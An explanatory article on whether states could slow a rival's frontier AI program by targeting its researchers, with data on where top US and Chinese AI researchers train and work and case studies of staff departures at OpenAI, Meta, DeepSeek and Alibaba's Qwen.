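# Targeting a rival's AI researchers to slow its program

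## What does slowing an AI program through its people involve?

A frontier AI program, such as OpenAI's in the United States or DeepSeek's in China, is a company's or state's effort to build the most capable general AI models. Governments have come to treat these programs as a source of military and economic power, and a state that fears a rival's progress may try to slow it. Most of the policy debate concerns hardware, above all American limits on selling advanced chips to China, but a state can also target the people who build the models. It can hire them away, restrict their travel, put them under legal pressure, induce them to defect or, as Israel did with Iran's nuclear scientists, kill them.

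All of these measures aim to delay the point at which the rival program reaches a given capability. The nuclear record suggests that delay, rather than a complete stop, is the realistic goal. Tobey (2012), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about attacks on nuclear scientists, called the possible advantages "modest at best" and expected the attacks to slow a weapons program without halting it. How useful a delay is depends on what the acting state does with the time.

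### Why talent is the exposed input

In *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, legal scholar Frazier (2025) names compute, data, algorithms, energy and talent as the five inputs that set the speed of AI progress. Compute is the chips and computing time used to train, test and run models. Data is the material the models learn from, algorithms are the methods of training and running them, and energy powers the data centers. Frazier argues that the United States already guards the first four inputs but has no comparable strategy for talent. Export controls cover chips, cybersecurity protects data and algorithms, trade secret law also protects algorithms, and the government has long treated power plants and transmission lines as assets to defend.

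Unlike chips, which stay where their owner installs them, researchers can resign, accept a better offer or board a flight, and a foreign government can recruit, threaten or harm them far from any guarded building. Researchers also hold part of another input, the laboratory's knowledge of its algorithms. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and never fully write it down. An engineer who has solved problems in several large training runs knows things that a newcomer will not find in the published papers. Historians and sociologists of science have long stressed the same kind of know-how in nuclear programs, where having the documents was not enough for a team to build the device.

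Researchers who leave can't take the compute with them, though, and much of their skill goes unused unless they find compute of a similar scale elsewhere. Some researchers are also harder to replace than others. The ones who matter most here are key persons, whose loss sets a program back more than an average colleague's would because a replacement is scarce or slow to train. They are not the same group as "top-tier" AI researchers, whom analysts count by a stated rule, usually authorship at a leading conference. A conference author may be easy to replace, while a hard-to-replace engineer who keeps a training cluster running may have published nothing. Frazier cites the $100 million signing bonuses that Meta reportedly offered to OpenAI staff as a sign of what a few experts are worth. But a bonus of that size only shows what one company would pay for an edge over its competitors, not how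 many months the other company would lose.

### The five measures

The measures differ in how much force they involve, and also in where the researcher's knowledge ends up.

| Measure | What the acting state does | Where the knowledge goes |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring away | Its companies or institutes offer better pay, more compute or a better life | To the new employer |
| Travel restriction | It refuses visas, or keeps researchers from returning home | It stays wherever the researcher has to stay |
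| Legal pressure | It prosecutes researchers, or forbids its own citizens to work for the rival | It stays with the researcher, who may still leave for the rival |
| Recruiting defectors | It induces people to leave the rival state's program for its own side | To the recruiting state |
| Killing | It kills researchers, often with the further aim of frightening others | It disappears, except for what colleagues and documents preserve |

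A defector leaves a state's program for a rival state, usually bringing knowledge along. Hiring away is similar but commercial, and the two are hard to tell apart when a government backs the employer. States can defend against both with exit controls, which forbid their own people to travel abroad or require them to get approval first.

The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark use a narrower term, "scientist targeting", for the violent end of the range. In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, it covers cases in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. They have collected nearly 100 instances from 1944 through 2025, in which at least four countries acted against nine national nuclear programs. The definition excludes visa rules and job offers, so the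 nuclear record is most useful for understanding the measures that an AI rival would probably use last.

### Four ways to cause harm to a program

The most obvious effect is a loss of labor. A team with fewer people runs fewer experiments and writes less code until it hires replacements. Any of the five measures can have this effect if it removes people from the program or keeps them from joining. The size of the effect depends on headcount and the labor market. A country that graduates many capable researchers each year fills ordinary vacancies quickly.

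When researchers leave, a program also loses their tacit knowledge, which takes longer to replace than their general ability. A new hire may be as capable as the departed colleague and still need months to learn the local code, which attempts have already failed, and how a particular model behaves. If the several people who share a piece of know-how leave together, nobody remains to teach it. A program can protect itself by spreading knowledge across teams and writing more of it down, though this takes time and makes secrets harder to keep.

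Measures against some researchers can also deter others. A prosecution may discourage students from entering a field or persuade foreign researchers to work elsewhere. Violence aims at the same effect with greater force. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, Israel accompanied its killings in 2025 with threats to a far larger group of Iranian scientists, apparently to pre-empt recovery and recruitment. Frazier describes a hypothetical attack on a handful of AI experts, after which some colleagues leave the field and a few move to a country that takes their security more seriously. But Jordan and Whitlark warn that a state may respond to killings by holding up the dead scientists as martyrs, rallying the public behind it and redoubling its effort.

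The fourth effect is the transfer of knowledge to the other side. Hiring researchers away and defection both have this effect, so they can change the gap between two programs even when the program that loses people barely slows down. Killing a researcher transfers no knowledge. Legal pressure and travel restrictions can transfer it in the wrong direction, if a researcher who can no longer work comfortably in one country takes a job in the rival country.

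### Who has raised the idea for AI

The most direct proposal is in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* (January 2025) by Rehman, a political scientist at the research organization RAND. He argued that managing talent would matter more to the contest over artificial general intelligence than tracking chips or models. His strategy for the United States involves preserving its own AI talent, capturing foreign talent and "targeting" an adversary's.

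Preserving starts with education, which Rehman concedes will take years or decades to produce results. For the short term, he wants Washington to stop Chinese technology groups from recruiting experts from American companies, and he favors an executive order banning US citizens from working for Chinese AI companies. Capturing relies on immigration, through green cards for all science and engineering doctoral graduates of accredited American universities, a visa for foreign founders and a larger Fulbright program.

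Much of what Rehman puts under "targeting" is also immigration policy, but intended partly to deprive the rival of talent. His main example is Russia. He cites an estimate that more than 100,000 information technology specialists left the country soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Biden administration proposed easing visa rules for highly educated Russians, but most of the emigrants settled in Central Asia or in neighbors such as Georgia and Armenia, and Russia later drew specialists back with draft deferments and cheap mortgages. Rehman regards this as a missed chance. He would combine a more generous offer, including family reunification so that a hostile government could not use relatives as hostages, with severe security vetting of Russian- and Chinese-born scientists. However, such vetting would make the offer less attractive to the people it is meant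 to draw.

Rehman also writes that if an adversary were clearly taking the lead, American officials might reluctantly have to return to darker precedents, "from the plot against Heisenberg to Operation Paperclip." In the first, in December 1944, an American agent attended a lecture by the German physicist Werner Heisenberg in Zurich with orders to shoot him if he gave any sign that Germany was close to having an atomic bomb. Operation Paperclip brought more than 1,600 German technologists to the United States. Rehman leaves assassination open as an option without recommending it.

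Neither precedent is evidence that targeting researchers delays a program. The agent spared Heisenberg, and the Allies later learned that Germany had been nowhere close to a weapon, so killing him would have delayed very little. Paperclip took people from a country that was losing the war or had already lost it, and the benefit was their later work on American rocketry. It supports the case for transfer but offers little evidence about slowing a rival whose program is still running.

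Frazier, writing in July 2025, also starts from the premise that AI experts are scarce and valuable, and concludes that the government should help protect them. He does give one example of how a government could slow a rival. About a quarter of the roughly 200 researchers behind DeepSeek had spent time at American academic institutions, and Frazier reasons that the United States could have delayed the company by monitoring those people and impeding their return to China. He adds that this is "not an endorsement of that tactic."

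People play a small part in the best-known theory of AI sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that reaches for sole dominance in AI can expect rivals to sabotage its projects. The paper mentions people as insiders whom a foreign service could blackmail, as objects of espionage, as travelers whom another state might press for secrets, and as immigrants worth attracting. But its escalation ladder, the ordered steps by which a state would raise the pressure on a rival, contains no measure against the researchers themselves. The paper also notes that AI laboratories spend far more on compute than on researchers, which helps explain why a saboteur would look at data centers first.

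In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney draws on the MAIM argument and his own thinking to list six kinds of action that China might take against an American bid for superintelligence. He thinks each is much less likely than the one before. Killing leading AI researchers comes third, after cyberattacks and covert sabotage of data centers and before missile strikes. Delaney gives about a 60% chance that China would mount a campaign that delays American AI development by at least six months, if it already expected near-total disempowerment. That estimate covers all six kinds of action, not the killing of researchers alone.

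*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a game. In the model, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. The result bears on whether states would interfere with each other's programs, but it does not settle whether targeting researchers would be a sensible way to do so.

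### A simple estimate of the delay

Neither Rehman nor Frazier puts a number on the delay, but a rough one takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose a program suddenly loses a share *s* of its effective work, meaning its useful output and not its headcount, and recovers steadily over *T* months. The shortfall starts at *s* and falls in a straight line to zero, so on average it is half of *s*. Over the whole recovery the program misses half of *s* times *T* months of full-team work, and once back at full strength it needs that much extra time to catch up:

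delay ≈ ½ × *s* × *T*

If a team of 200 loses 50 average members, a quarter of its capacity, and replaces them in 6 months, the delay is 0.75 months, or about three weeks. If those 50 did half of the team's effective work and take 18 months to replace, the delay is 4.5 months. Frazier's DeepSeek illustration uses the same head counts. His claim that the United States could have delayed the company holds in both cases, but in the first the delay would hardly be noticeable. The larger share of work accounts for a factor of two in the sixfold difference and the slower recovery for a factor of three, so replacement time deserves at least as much attention as the ability of the people lost.

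Delaney's six-month threshold is hard to reach by this calculation. A program would have to lose half its effective work and take two years to recover, or lose all of it and take one year to rebuild.

Three of the four effects enter the formula directly. Lost labor sets a minimum for *s*, lost tacit knowledge raises *s* and *T*, and deterrence lengthens *T* because fewer people apply for the vacant jobs. The fourth, transfer, is not in the formula because it speeds up the other program, but it can be the larger effect. If a second team of 200 hires those 50 average researchers, gives them enough compute and puts them to work at once, its output rises by a quarter. After three months it has gained 0.75 months of work, as much as the first team will lose in total, and the gain keeps growing.

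The formula rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that a shortage of people is what currently limits the pace of research. If a program has more good ideas than chips to test them on, the remaining staff can keep the chips busy and the delay shrinks, perhaps to almost nothing. The second is that output is proportional to effective labor. When large teams duplicate work, as they often do, losing a quarter of the people reduces progress by less than a quarter. The formula can also underestimate the delay if one missing specialist holds up everyone who depends on that person's part.

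A program also suffers the full delay only if it recovers before reaching its goal. A team that was six months from its goal when it lost half its effective work, and needed 18 months to recover, would arrive about 3.5 months late instead of the full 4.5. Slowing one company also doesn't necessarily slow its country. When a researcher moves between two laboratories in the same city, the first may slow down while the national effort loses nothing.

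## Where do the leading AI researchers of the United States and China train and work?

How much a country can lose if its AI researchers are targeted depends on how many leading researchers work there, where they came from and how readily they move. The Global AI Talent Tracker, a project of the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, was the standard source on all three for several years. Its first edition came out with *America’s Got AI Talent* (2020) and its second as *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). MacroPolo has since closed and its numbers are dated, but the most useful newer counts build on its sample or copy its method.

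### How the tracker counts

The tracker covers people who wrote papers for NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which many in the field consider the top AI conference. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, its staff drew a random sample of accepted papers and looked up every author on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. The first edition sampled 175 papers with 675 authors from the 2019 conference, and the second sampled 186 papers with 867 authors from 2022. Both have a margin of error of 7% at the 95% confidence level, so small changes between them may be sampling error.

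A "top-tier" researcher in this data is anyone who co-wrote a paper accepted by NeurIPS. MacroPolo describes the group as roughly the top 20% because the conference accepted about 22% of submissions in 2019 and 26% in 2022. That figure is a share of submitted papers, and nobody knows what share of the world's AI researchers the group makes up.

The staff defined the "most elite" group, the top 2%, as authors whose papers the conference had picked for oral presentation. They looked up all 955 of these authors for 2022, which removes sampling error. But oral presentations made up 0.5% of submissions in 2019 and about 1.8% in 2022, so the 2019 group was much more exclusive, and a trend drawn between the two years is unreliable.

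Country of origin means the country of a researcher's first degree. Graduate country means the country of the highest degree they have earned or are working toward, and workplace means their current affiliation. Doctoral students count as working where they study.

### From 2019 to 2025

The number of Chinese-educated researchers among NeurIPS authors was already growing before the first edition. MacroPolo (2019) counted about 100 in 2009 and nearly 1,000 a decade later.

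In the 2019 sample, 29% of authors earned their first degree in China and 20% in the United States, but 59% worked at US institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. Graduate school accounts for much of the difference. Most foreign researchers at American institutions first came to the country for a graduate degree. MacroPolo found that 88% of the Chinese researchers who did graduate study in the United States stayed to work there, while 10% went back to China.

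By 2022 the share of researchers with a first degree from China had jumped to 47%. Researchers had also become less mobile. In the second edition 42% worked outside the country of their first degree, down from a little over half in the first.

The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) is the newest count to use the tracker's method. It sampled 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors from the December 2025 conference and traced their education with AI and manual searches. The table compares its results with those of the two earlier editions. For 2022, the workplace shares come from a later Carnegie Endowment study, the American first-degree share from Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*, and the share of Chinese graduates at US institutions from KrASIA.

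| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree: working in China | 34% | 58% | 68% |
| Of those at US institutions: with a Chinese first degree | 27% | 38% | 35% |

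China's rise comes about equally from producing more researchers and from keeping a larger fraction of them. In 2019 Chinese graduates working in China made up about 10% of all authors (29% times 34%), and by 2025 they made up about 35% (51% times 68%). Producing more researchers would have raised the share to only 17% by itself, and keeping a larger fraction of them would have raised it to 20%.

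The American share of NeurIPS fell from 59% in 2019 to 32% in 2025, but the amount of American work roughly doubled because the conference grew from 1,428 accepted papers to more than 5,000. Both countries' pools of researchers grew, China's much faster.

China's five-point lead in 2025 is also less certain than a sample of almost 4,000 people would suggest, because co-authors often work in the same country. In the worst case, this makes the effective sample closer to 600, and a five-point gap could then be chance. The Economist projects that top researchers based in China could outnumber those based in America by two to one in 2028, but the projection assumes that the trend of the past decade continues, and it has all the problems of counting by conference papers.

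### Who stays and who returns

All the figures in the table are stocks, which count where people are at one date. Flows count how many people move during a period, and the two can trend in different directions for years. If newcomers stop arriving in a country with many mid-career researchers, its stock will hardly change at first.

Something like this may be happening in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported Stanford's finding that the number of AI scholars moving to the country had dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the past year. More researchers were still entering than leaving. The figures cover scholars from all countries, so they don't show how much of the drop comes from fewer Chinese scholars moving there.

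*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, provides the best evidence on people who had already arrived. Of the 675 authors in the 2019 sample, 100 had a Chinese first degree and worked or studied at a US institution. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. With only 100 people, the true stay rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. The group lost only around 2% of its members a year, through a period that included the pandemic, visa trouble and a string of prosecutions.

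This is close to the older norm. The New York Times cited a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that, through 2018, nine out of ten Chinese nationals who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. Scientists in general seem to have become more likely to leave. Figures compiled by ICAS for US-based scientists of Chinese descent in all fields show about 900 departures in 2010 and about 2,600 in 2021. The share going to China rose from 48% to 67%, so roughly four times as many moved there in 2021 as in 2010.

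Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were still completing doctorates or postdoctoral work. The ten who left for China were unusually prominent. Two founded startups, including Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Two took leadership roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. A stay rate gives everyone equal weight, so it can look reassuring even when the people who leave matter more than average.

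The Economist reports a trend that seems to contradict Carnegie's. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad, 12% had returned to China in 2019 and 28% had by 2025. But this return rate and Carnegie's stay rate cover different groups. Carnegie's rate covers people who were in the United States in 2019, whether or not they still publish, and leaves out anyone who had gone home before then. The return rate covers people with a paper at the latest conference who studied in any foreign country, and it counts returns from any year. A researcher who joins a secretive American laboratory and stops publishing drops out of the return rate, while one who becomes a professor in Beijing and still publishes stays in it. Some of the rise is therefore probably due to who publishes. This is unlikely to explain all of it, since the journalists also interviewed young researchers who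 had recently moved back and cited good jobs and family.

Both rates depend on when they are measured. *China AI Atlas*, an early-stage project that groups Chinese-affiliated AI authors by the year of their doctorate, has 164 people in its 2015 cohort and 1,480 in its 2025 cohort. It notes that many in the large recent cohorts are still in postdoctoral posts or first jobs and have not yet decided whether to go home. Returns could therefore rise in the coming years even if each cohort behaves like the last.

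Sheehan and Zhuang are less worried about researchers leaving the United States, since few have, than about the growing share of talented Chinese students who seem to start and finish their training in China. By a rough calculation from the table, the share of Chinese-educated authors who work at US institutions fell from 56% in 2019 to about 22% in 2025 (35% of the 32% who work at US institutions, divided by 51%). Since few of the earlier arrivals left, most of that fall must come from new researchers who stayed in China or, less often, went to a third country, and from US-based authors who no longer publish.

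### The people behind DeepSeek

Conference samples cover researchers from across a country. The most detailed public study of a single frontier AI program's researchers is Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), published by the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalog of research publications, for the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers, which appeared between January 2024 and January 2025. OpenAlex had profiles for 211 of them and affiliation histories for 201.

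Of those 201 people, 111, or 55%, had only ever had Chinese affiliations. Another 49, or 24%, had had an American one at some point, and Frazier uses them to illustrate how Washington might have delayed the company. The catalog shows 31 of the 49 with a US affiliation for a single year, nine for two to four years and nine for five years or more. Their median citation count was 565, against 249 for all authors.

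A Hoover Institution (2026) update added two later papers, on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models, which brought the number of authors to 356. The share with purely Chinese careers barely changed, at 145 of the 271 people with known affiliations, or 53.5%. The number with any US affiliation rose to 80, or about 30%, a slightly higher share than before. So DeepSeek did not become more home-grown as it expanded, though the update used a stricter rule for including authors, which makes the two years hard to compare exactly.

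The update also reports that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and treats this as evidence that American institutions fail to retain the people they train. The figure can't support that conclusion, because everyone in the study wrote papers for a Chinese company. A Chinese researcher who studied in California and stayed there had almost no chance of being included. Carnegie's follow-up starts with researchers in the United States and gives a far better estimate of retention. The Hoover data do show that at most three in ten of the researchers behind one successful Chinese program had trained or worked in the United States.

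Even that figure may be too high. OpenAlex assigns papers to people partly by name, and romanized Chinese names often belong to many scientists. The list of American institutions linked to DeepSeek's authors includes Pfizer, Amgen, Boston Children's Hospital and a fuel-cell manufacturer, where language-model engineers are unlikely to have worked. Some of these entries probably belong to other people with the same name, and a mistaken match could easily show up as one of the many one-year stays. The authors were also not all researchers. Of the 197 people credited on the V3 report, 30 worked on data annotation and 17 in business and compliance.

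This may help explain why accounts of DeepSeek conflict. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes the DeepSeek model that startled markets in January 2025 as the work of a team educated entirely in China. The Economist makes a narrower claim, that none of the core contributors to the R1 model held a degree from outside China. DeepSeek named 18 core contributors to R1 among nearly 200 authors. Hoover would count a visiting year at an American university as a US affiliation even though it produces no degree, so The Economist's claim and Hoover's figure of a quarter can both be true. Brookings' claim is harder to reconcile with Hoover's figures, unless "educated" refers only to degrees.

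### Where the numbers mislead

The most serious gap is unpublished work. American frontier companies now keep much of their research secret, while Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to be promoted and Chinese companies release more of their models openly. These differences raise China's share of NeurIPS authors relative to its share of the people building the most capable models, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

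Staff lists give a partial view of individual American companies. The Economist examined 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The list included marketing, design and leadership staff, so the share among researchers may well be higher. When Meta set up its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, half of its researchers came from China, according to a leaked list. These figures fall on either side of the 35% that the conference data give for American institutions as a whole.

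First degrees are also an imperfect guide to nationality. A Chinese citizen who went to the United States for college counts as American, and someone who left China after college and has been a US citizen for 15 years still counts as Chinese. This matters little for measuring where talent comes from but a good deal for restrictions, because visa rules depend on citizenship and researchers who have become US citizens no longer need visas.

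The ranking depends on where the line for "top" falls, and defensible thresholds can show China either ahead or far behind. At the 2018 conference, MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers did about 9% of the most elite work but about a quarter of the work in the wider tier. In 2022, 47% of the top 20% of researchers came from China and 18% from the United States, but in the top 2% the shares were 26% and 28%, according to MIT Technology Review (2024). Figures for where researchers work vary just as much. Caixin's *China Has Only a Fraction of the U.S.’ Top AI Research Talent* (2023) reported that a list of 2,000 leading researchers, compiled for 2022 by Tsinghua University's academic search platform, placed 57.3% of them in the United States and 11.6% in China. The NeurIPS sample for the same year placed 42% in the United States and 28% in China.

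### Which country has more to lose?

When MacroPolo published its first edition, Washington was debating limits on Chinese students. MacroPolo used its data to estimate what the United States would lose, assuming that everyone affected would go home. Cancelling only Chinese students' visas would have cut the number of top-tier students in the United States by 32% and more than tripled the number in China. Removing every researcher of Chinese origin would have cut the number of top-tier researchers in the United States by 29%, more than doubled the number in China and reduced the American lead by two-thirds.

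In the same exercise with the 2025 figures, the United States would lose a larger share of its conference authors, 35%, but China would gain less because it now has so many researchers of its own. China's share would rise from 37% to 48%, an increase of about 30%, whereas with the earlier figures it would have doubled. Both estimates overstate the effect, since many of these researchers are US citizens or would take jobs in Canada or Europe rather than go back to China.

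China has no comparable group of foreigners to lose. Its institutions employ 37 percent of the authors, and Chinese graduates account for about 35 of those 37 percentage points. China does depend on other countries for training and for researchers who return from abroad, as the careers of Carnegie's ten returnees show. But it depends on them less than it used to, because about two-thirds of Chinese-educated authors now work in China and more than half of DeepSeek's known authors have no recorded affiliation outside the country.

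ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, calls the contest for AI talent largely zero-sum because each Chinese-born researcher who works in America is one fewer for China. That is true of any one researcher at a given moment, but losing researchers affects the two countries differently. China educates about half of the researchers who publish at the leading conference, so it has a large pool at home from which to replace those who leave. The United States educates 12% of them and fills most of its positions with people from elsewhere. On present figures, the United States would therefore lose more if movement between the two countries stopped, whether because Washington closed the border or because Beijing imposed exit controls.

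If a single American laboratory lost every employee with a Chinese degree, the delay could be small or serious, depending on their share of the staff. Suppose these employees did as much work on average as their colleagues and replacing them took a year. By the simple formula for delay, the laboratory would fall behind by a little under a month if they made up 15% of its staff, and by three months if they made up half.

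## Does a frontier AI program depend on a few people?

The formula calculates delay from how much of a program's effective work is lost and how long the program takes to recover. Both are large if the program depends on a few people, and small if their colleagues can cover for them. Outsiders can't observe either directly, so both sides of the argument rely on indirect evidence.

### The case for dependence

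The teams at the center of some programs are small. Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* puts the core team behind Alibaba's Qwen models at slightly more than 100 people. The Hoover Institution identified a key team of 31 DeepSeek researchers who appear on all seven papers it examined. A year earlier, when there were only five papers, the group was the same size. Anyone on all seven is also on the first five, so these are probably the same 31 people. Some of them may have left, though, because authors can still receive credit for earlier work after leaving.

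Large training runs also call for judgment that is hard to write down. When Meta trained OPT-175B, released in 2022, its engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months because machines failed or training became unstable. Each time, somebody had to decide how far back to restart and which settings to change. Mistakes at this scale can waste weeks of compute. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* relays a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025.

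Researchers differ greatly in how much they produce. William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, found in 1957 that publication rates in American research laboratories roughly followed a lognormal distribution, in which a few people far outproduce the rest. He suggested that a successful paper requires several abilities whose effects multiply. Someone who is 50% better at each of eight steps would then produce about 25 times as much (1.5 to the eighth power). In a lognormal distribution, the most productive people account for this share of all output:

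share = Φ(σ − *z*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of output, *z* is the cut-off for the top group (1.28 for the top tenth), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The top tenth produce 22% of the output if σ is 0.5, and 39% if it is 1. If recovery takes a year, losing them would delay a team by 1.3 and 2.3 months respectively, compared with 0.6 months for losing a random tenth of the staff.

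AI companies don't publish the data an outsider would need to work out σ. Paper counts are a poor substitute because senior people get credit for others' work, and a researcher with more compute can test more ideas regardless of talent.

Startups offer more direct evidence. A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and released its first Claude model in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. Two Meta researchers who co-wrote the first Llama paper and a researcher from Google DeepMind founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, and released a competitive small model by September. These startups are good evidence that a few experienced people, with enough money and chips, can rebuild much of what their old employer knew. They are much weaker evidence that a program can't do without those people, because OpenAI and Meta both kept releasing better models after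 losing them.

### The case against

Hundreds of people now work on a frontier model. ByteDance's Seed team, which trains the company's foundation models, reportedly has close to 2,000 employees. DeepSeek credited about 150 researchers and engineers on its V3 model in December 2024 and nearly 300 on V4 in April 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026). DeepSeek's lists overstate how many people are essential because they include minor contributors, but they show how many colleagues have seen the work from the inside and could take over part of it.

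Much of the knowledge is also in writing. A laboratory keeps its code when an engineer leaves, and many methods are public. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on that model, cites a Moonshot paper on scaling up an optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training), a ByteDance paper on connecting a network's layers, and a post by Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer founded, on training one model from another. DeepSeek could read this work without hiring anyone from these laboratories. Published methods usually leave out important details, such as the exact mix of training data, but they reduce how much a newcomer must discover.

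Rival groups also reach similar results within months. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing the training method. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and Moonshot announced its own the same day. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that relaxing safety rules can't secure a lasting lead, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The same evidence limits what a state can expect from removing a few researchers, because if other laboratories can find a method within months, its inventors are hard to replace only until then.

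A follower knows that a method works and can often study the leader's model, while the leader's researchers had to find out which of many ideas were worth a large training run. So a frontier program could depend heavily on a few people even if others can imitate its work quickly. Fast imitation does suggest that a program some months behind the leader, as DeepSeek described itself in its V4 report, would be hurt less by losing key people than the leader would.

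### What happened after people left OpenAI and Meta

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The company reinstated him within days, so the episode doesn't show what effect a mass departure would have had.

Most of OpenAI's actual losses came in 2024. The chief scientist left in May, and a co-founder who had led post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant) left in August. The chief technology officer, the chief research officer and a vice president of research all announced their exits on the same day in September. OpenAI released the full version of o1 that December, o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was 29 months, compared with 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

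The company seemed to slow down very little, but it promoted a new chief scientist from within on the day the old one left, more than doubled its staff within about a year and bought far more compute. With the same resources and its original leaders, it might have released its models sooner. Version numbers also don't reliably measure progress, because they are a marketing decision and a company can give the name GPT-5 to whatever model it has ready.

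Meta lost most of Llama's small founding team. Its first Llama paper, published in February 2023, had 14 authors, and 11 of them had left by May 2025. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Llama 3 in April 2024 and a much larger 405-billion-parameter version in July 2024. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta then went on a hiring spree.

After Llama's first authors left, Meta released two stronger generations before Llama 4, which weakens the case for blaming Llama 4's problems on their departure. Meta had also moved the work from its research laboratory to a new, larger product group in 2023. An outsider can't separate the effect of losing the authors from the effect of reorganizing the work around different people.

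### DeepSeek's departures and the wait for V4

DeepSeek marks contributors who have left with an asterisk, which makes its departures unusually easy to track. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) marked at least nine of roughly 150 researchers and engineers. The V4 list marked ten of nearly 300, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) marked at least four more people in September 2026. Each list covers only people who contributed to that model, so the counts miss anyone who left before work on it began, but they don't suggest a mass departure.

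Headcounts may not reflect how important the people who left were. Chinese press reports, summarized by ChinaTalk, describe losses of core staff in language models, agents, text recognition and multimodal work. *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026), an article in the Chinese venture-capital outlet PEdaily, lists four prominent researchers who left. One became head of Xiaomi's model laboratory, one joined Tencent, one became chief scientist at a self-driving company, and one became a leader of ByteDance's work on agents.

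DeepSeek released V4 in late April 2026, 16 months after V3. Fortune (2026) reported that the company placed the model slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4. V4's developers estimated in their technical report that it trailed the frontier by three to six months, but ChinaTalk thought the gap was larger.

The wait had several possible causes besides departures. According to 36Kr, DeepSeek had trouble moving its training software from Nvidia to Huawei chips, its staff disagreed about the direction of training, and it was short of compute and cash. The timing also makes departures less likely to be the main cause. Three of the four people on Feng's list took their new jobs between late 2025 and April 2026, well after the failed training run. The fourth joined Xiaomi in November 2025, but the V3 report of December 2024 already uses an asterisk to mark that person as having left, which was before DeepSeek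 released R1, its most celebrated model. Some researchers may have left because V4 was in trouble, or because DeepSeek didn't have enough revenue to match its rivals' offers.

Nevertheless, 冯 reports that DeepSeek's founder told investors in the first half of 2026 that the team's stability was the biggest risk on the way to artificial general intelligence and a core interest on which he could not compromise. After the company raised money and granted stock options, news of further departures became rare. But a founder who wants investors to stop poaching his staff has reason to stress how much he depends on those employees.

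### The resignations at Qwen

Alibaba's case is more sudden and therefore more informative. The technical lead of Qwen resigned on March 3, 2026. The head of post-training left the same day, according to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead*, and the head of Qwen's coding models had already gone to Meta in January. Several younger researchers reportedly resigned too. Alibaba's chief executive addressed an emergency meeting about 12 hours after the lead announced his exit. One investor told 36Kr that if the group really left, rebuilding the team could set Qwen back at least six months to a year.

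Alibaba kept releasing new models after the departures. By April 2 it had launched Qwen3.6-Plus, which Constellation Research's *Alibaba's Qwen launches new flagship LLM with Qwen 3.6-Plus* (2026) described as its flagship. That launch is weak evidence about the effect of the departures, because the team must have done most of the work on the model before March. The later releases are better evidence. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* ranked the next flagship among the top models built in China, and Alibaba followed it with Qwen3.8-Max and, on November 16, Qwen4-Max. The company says that Qwen4-Max beats Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol at coding, but Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model, claims it beats GPT-6.1-Sol* notes that nobody has independently verified those results, and the claimed margins are under two points.

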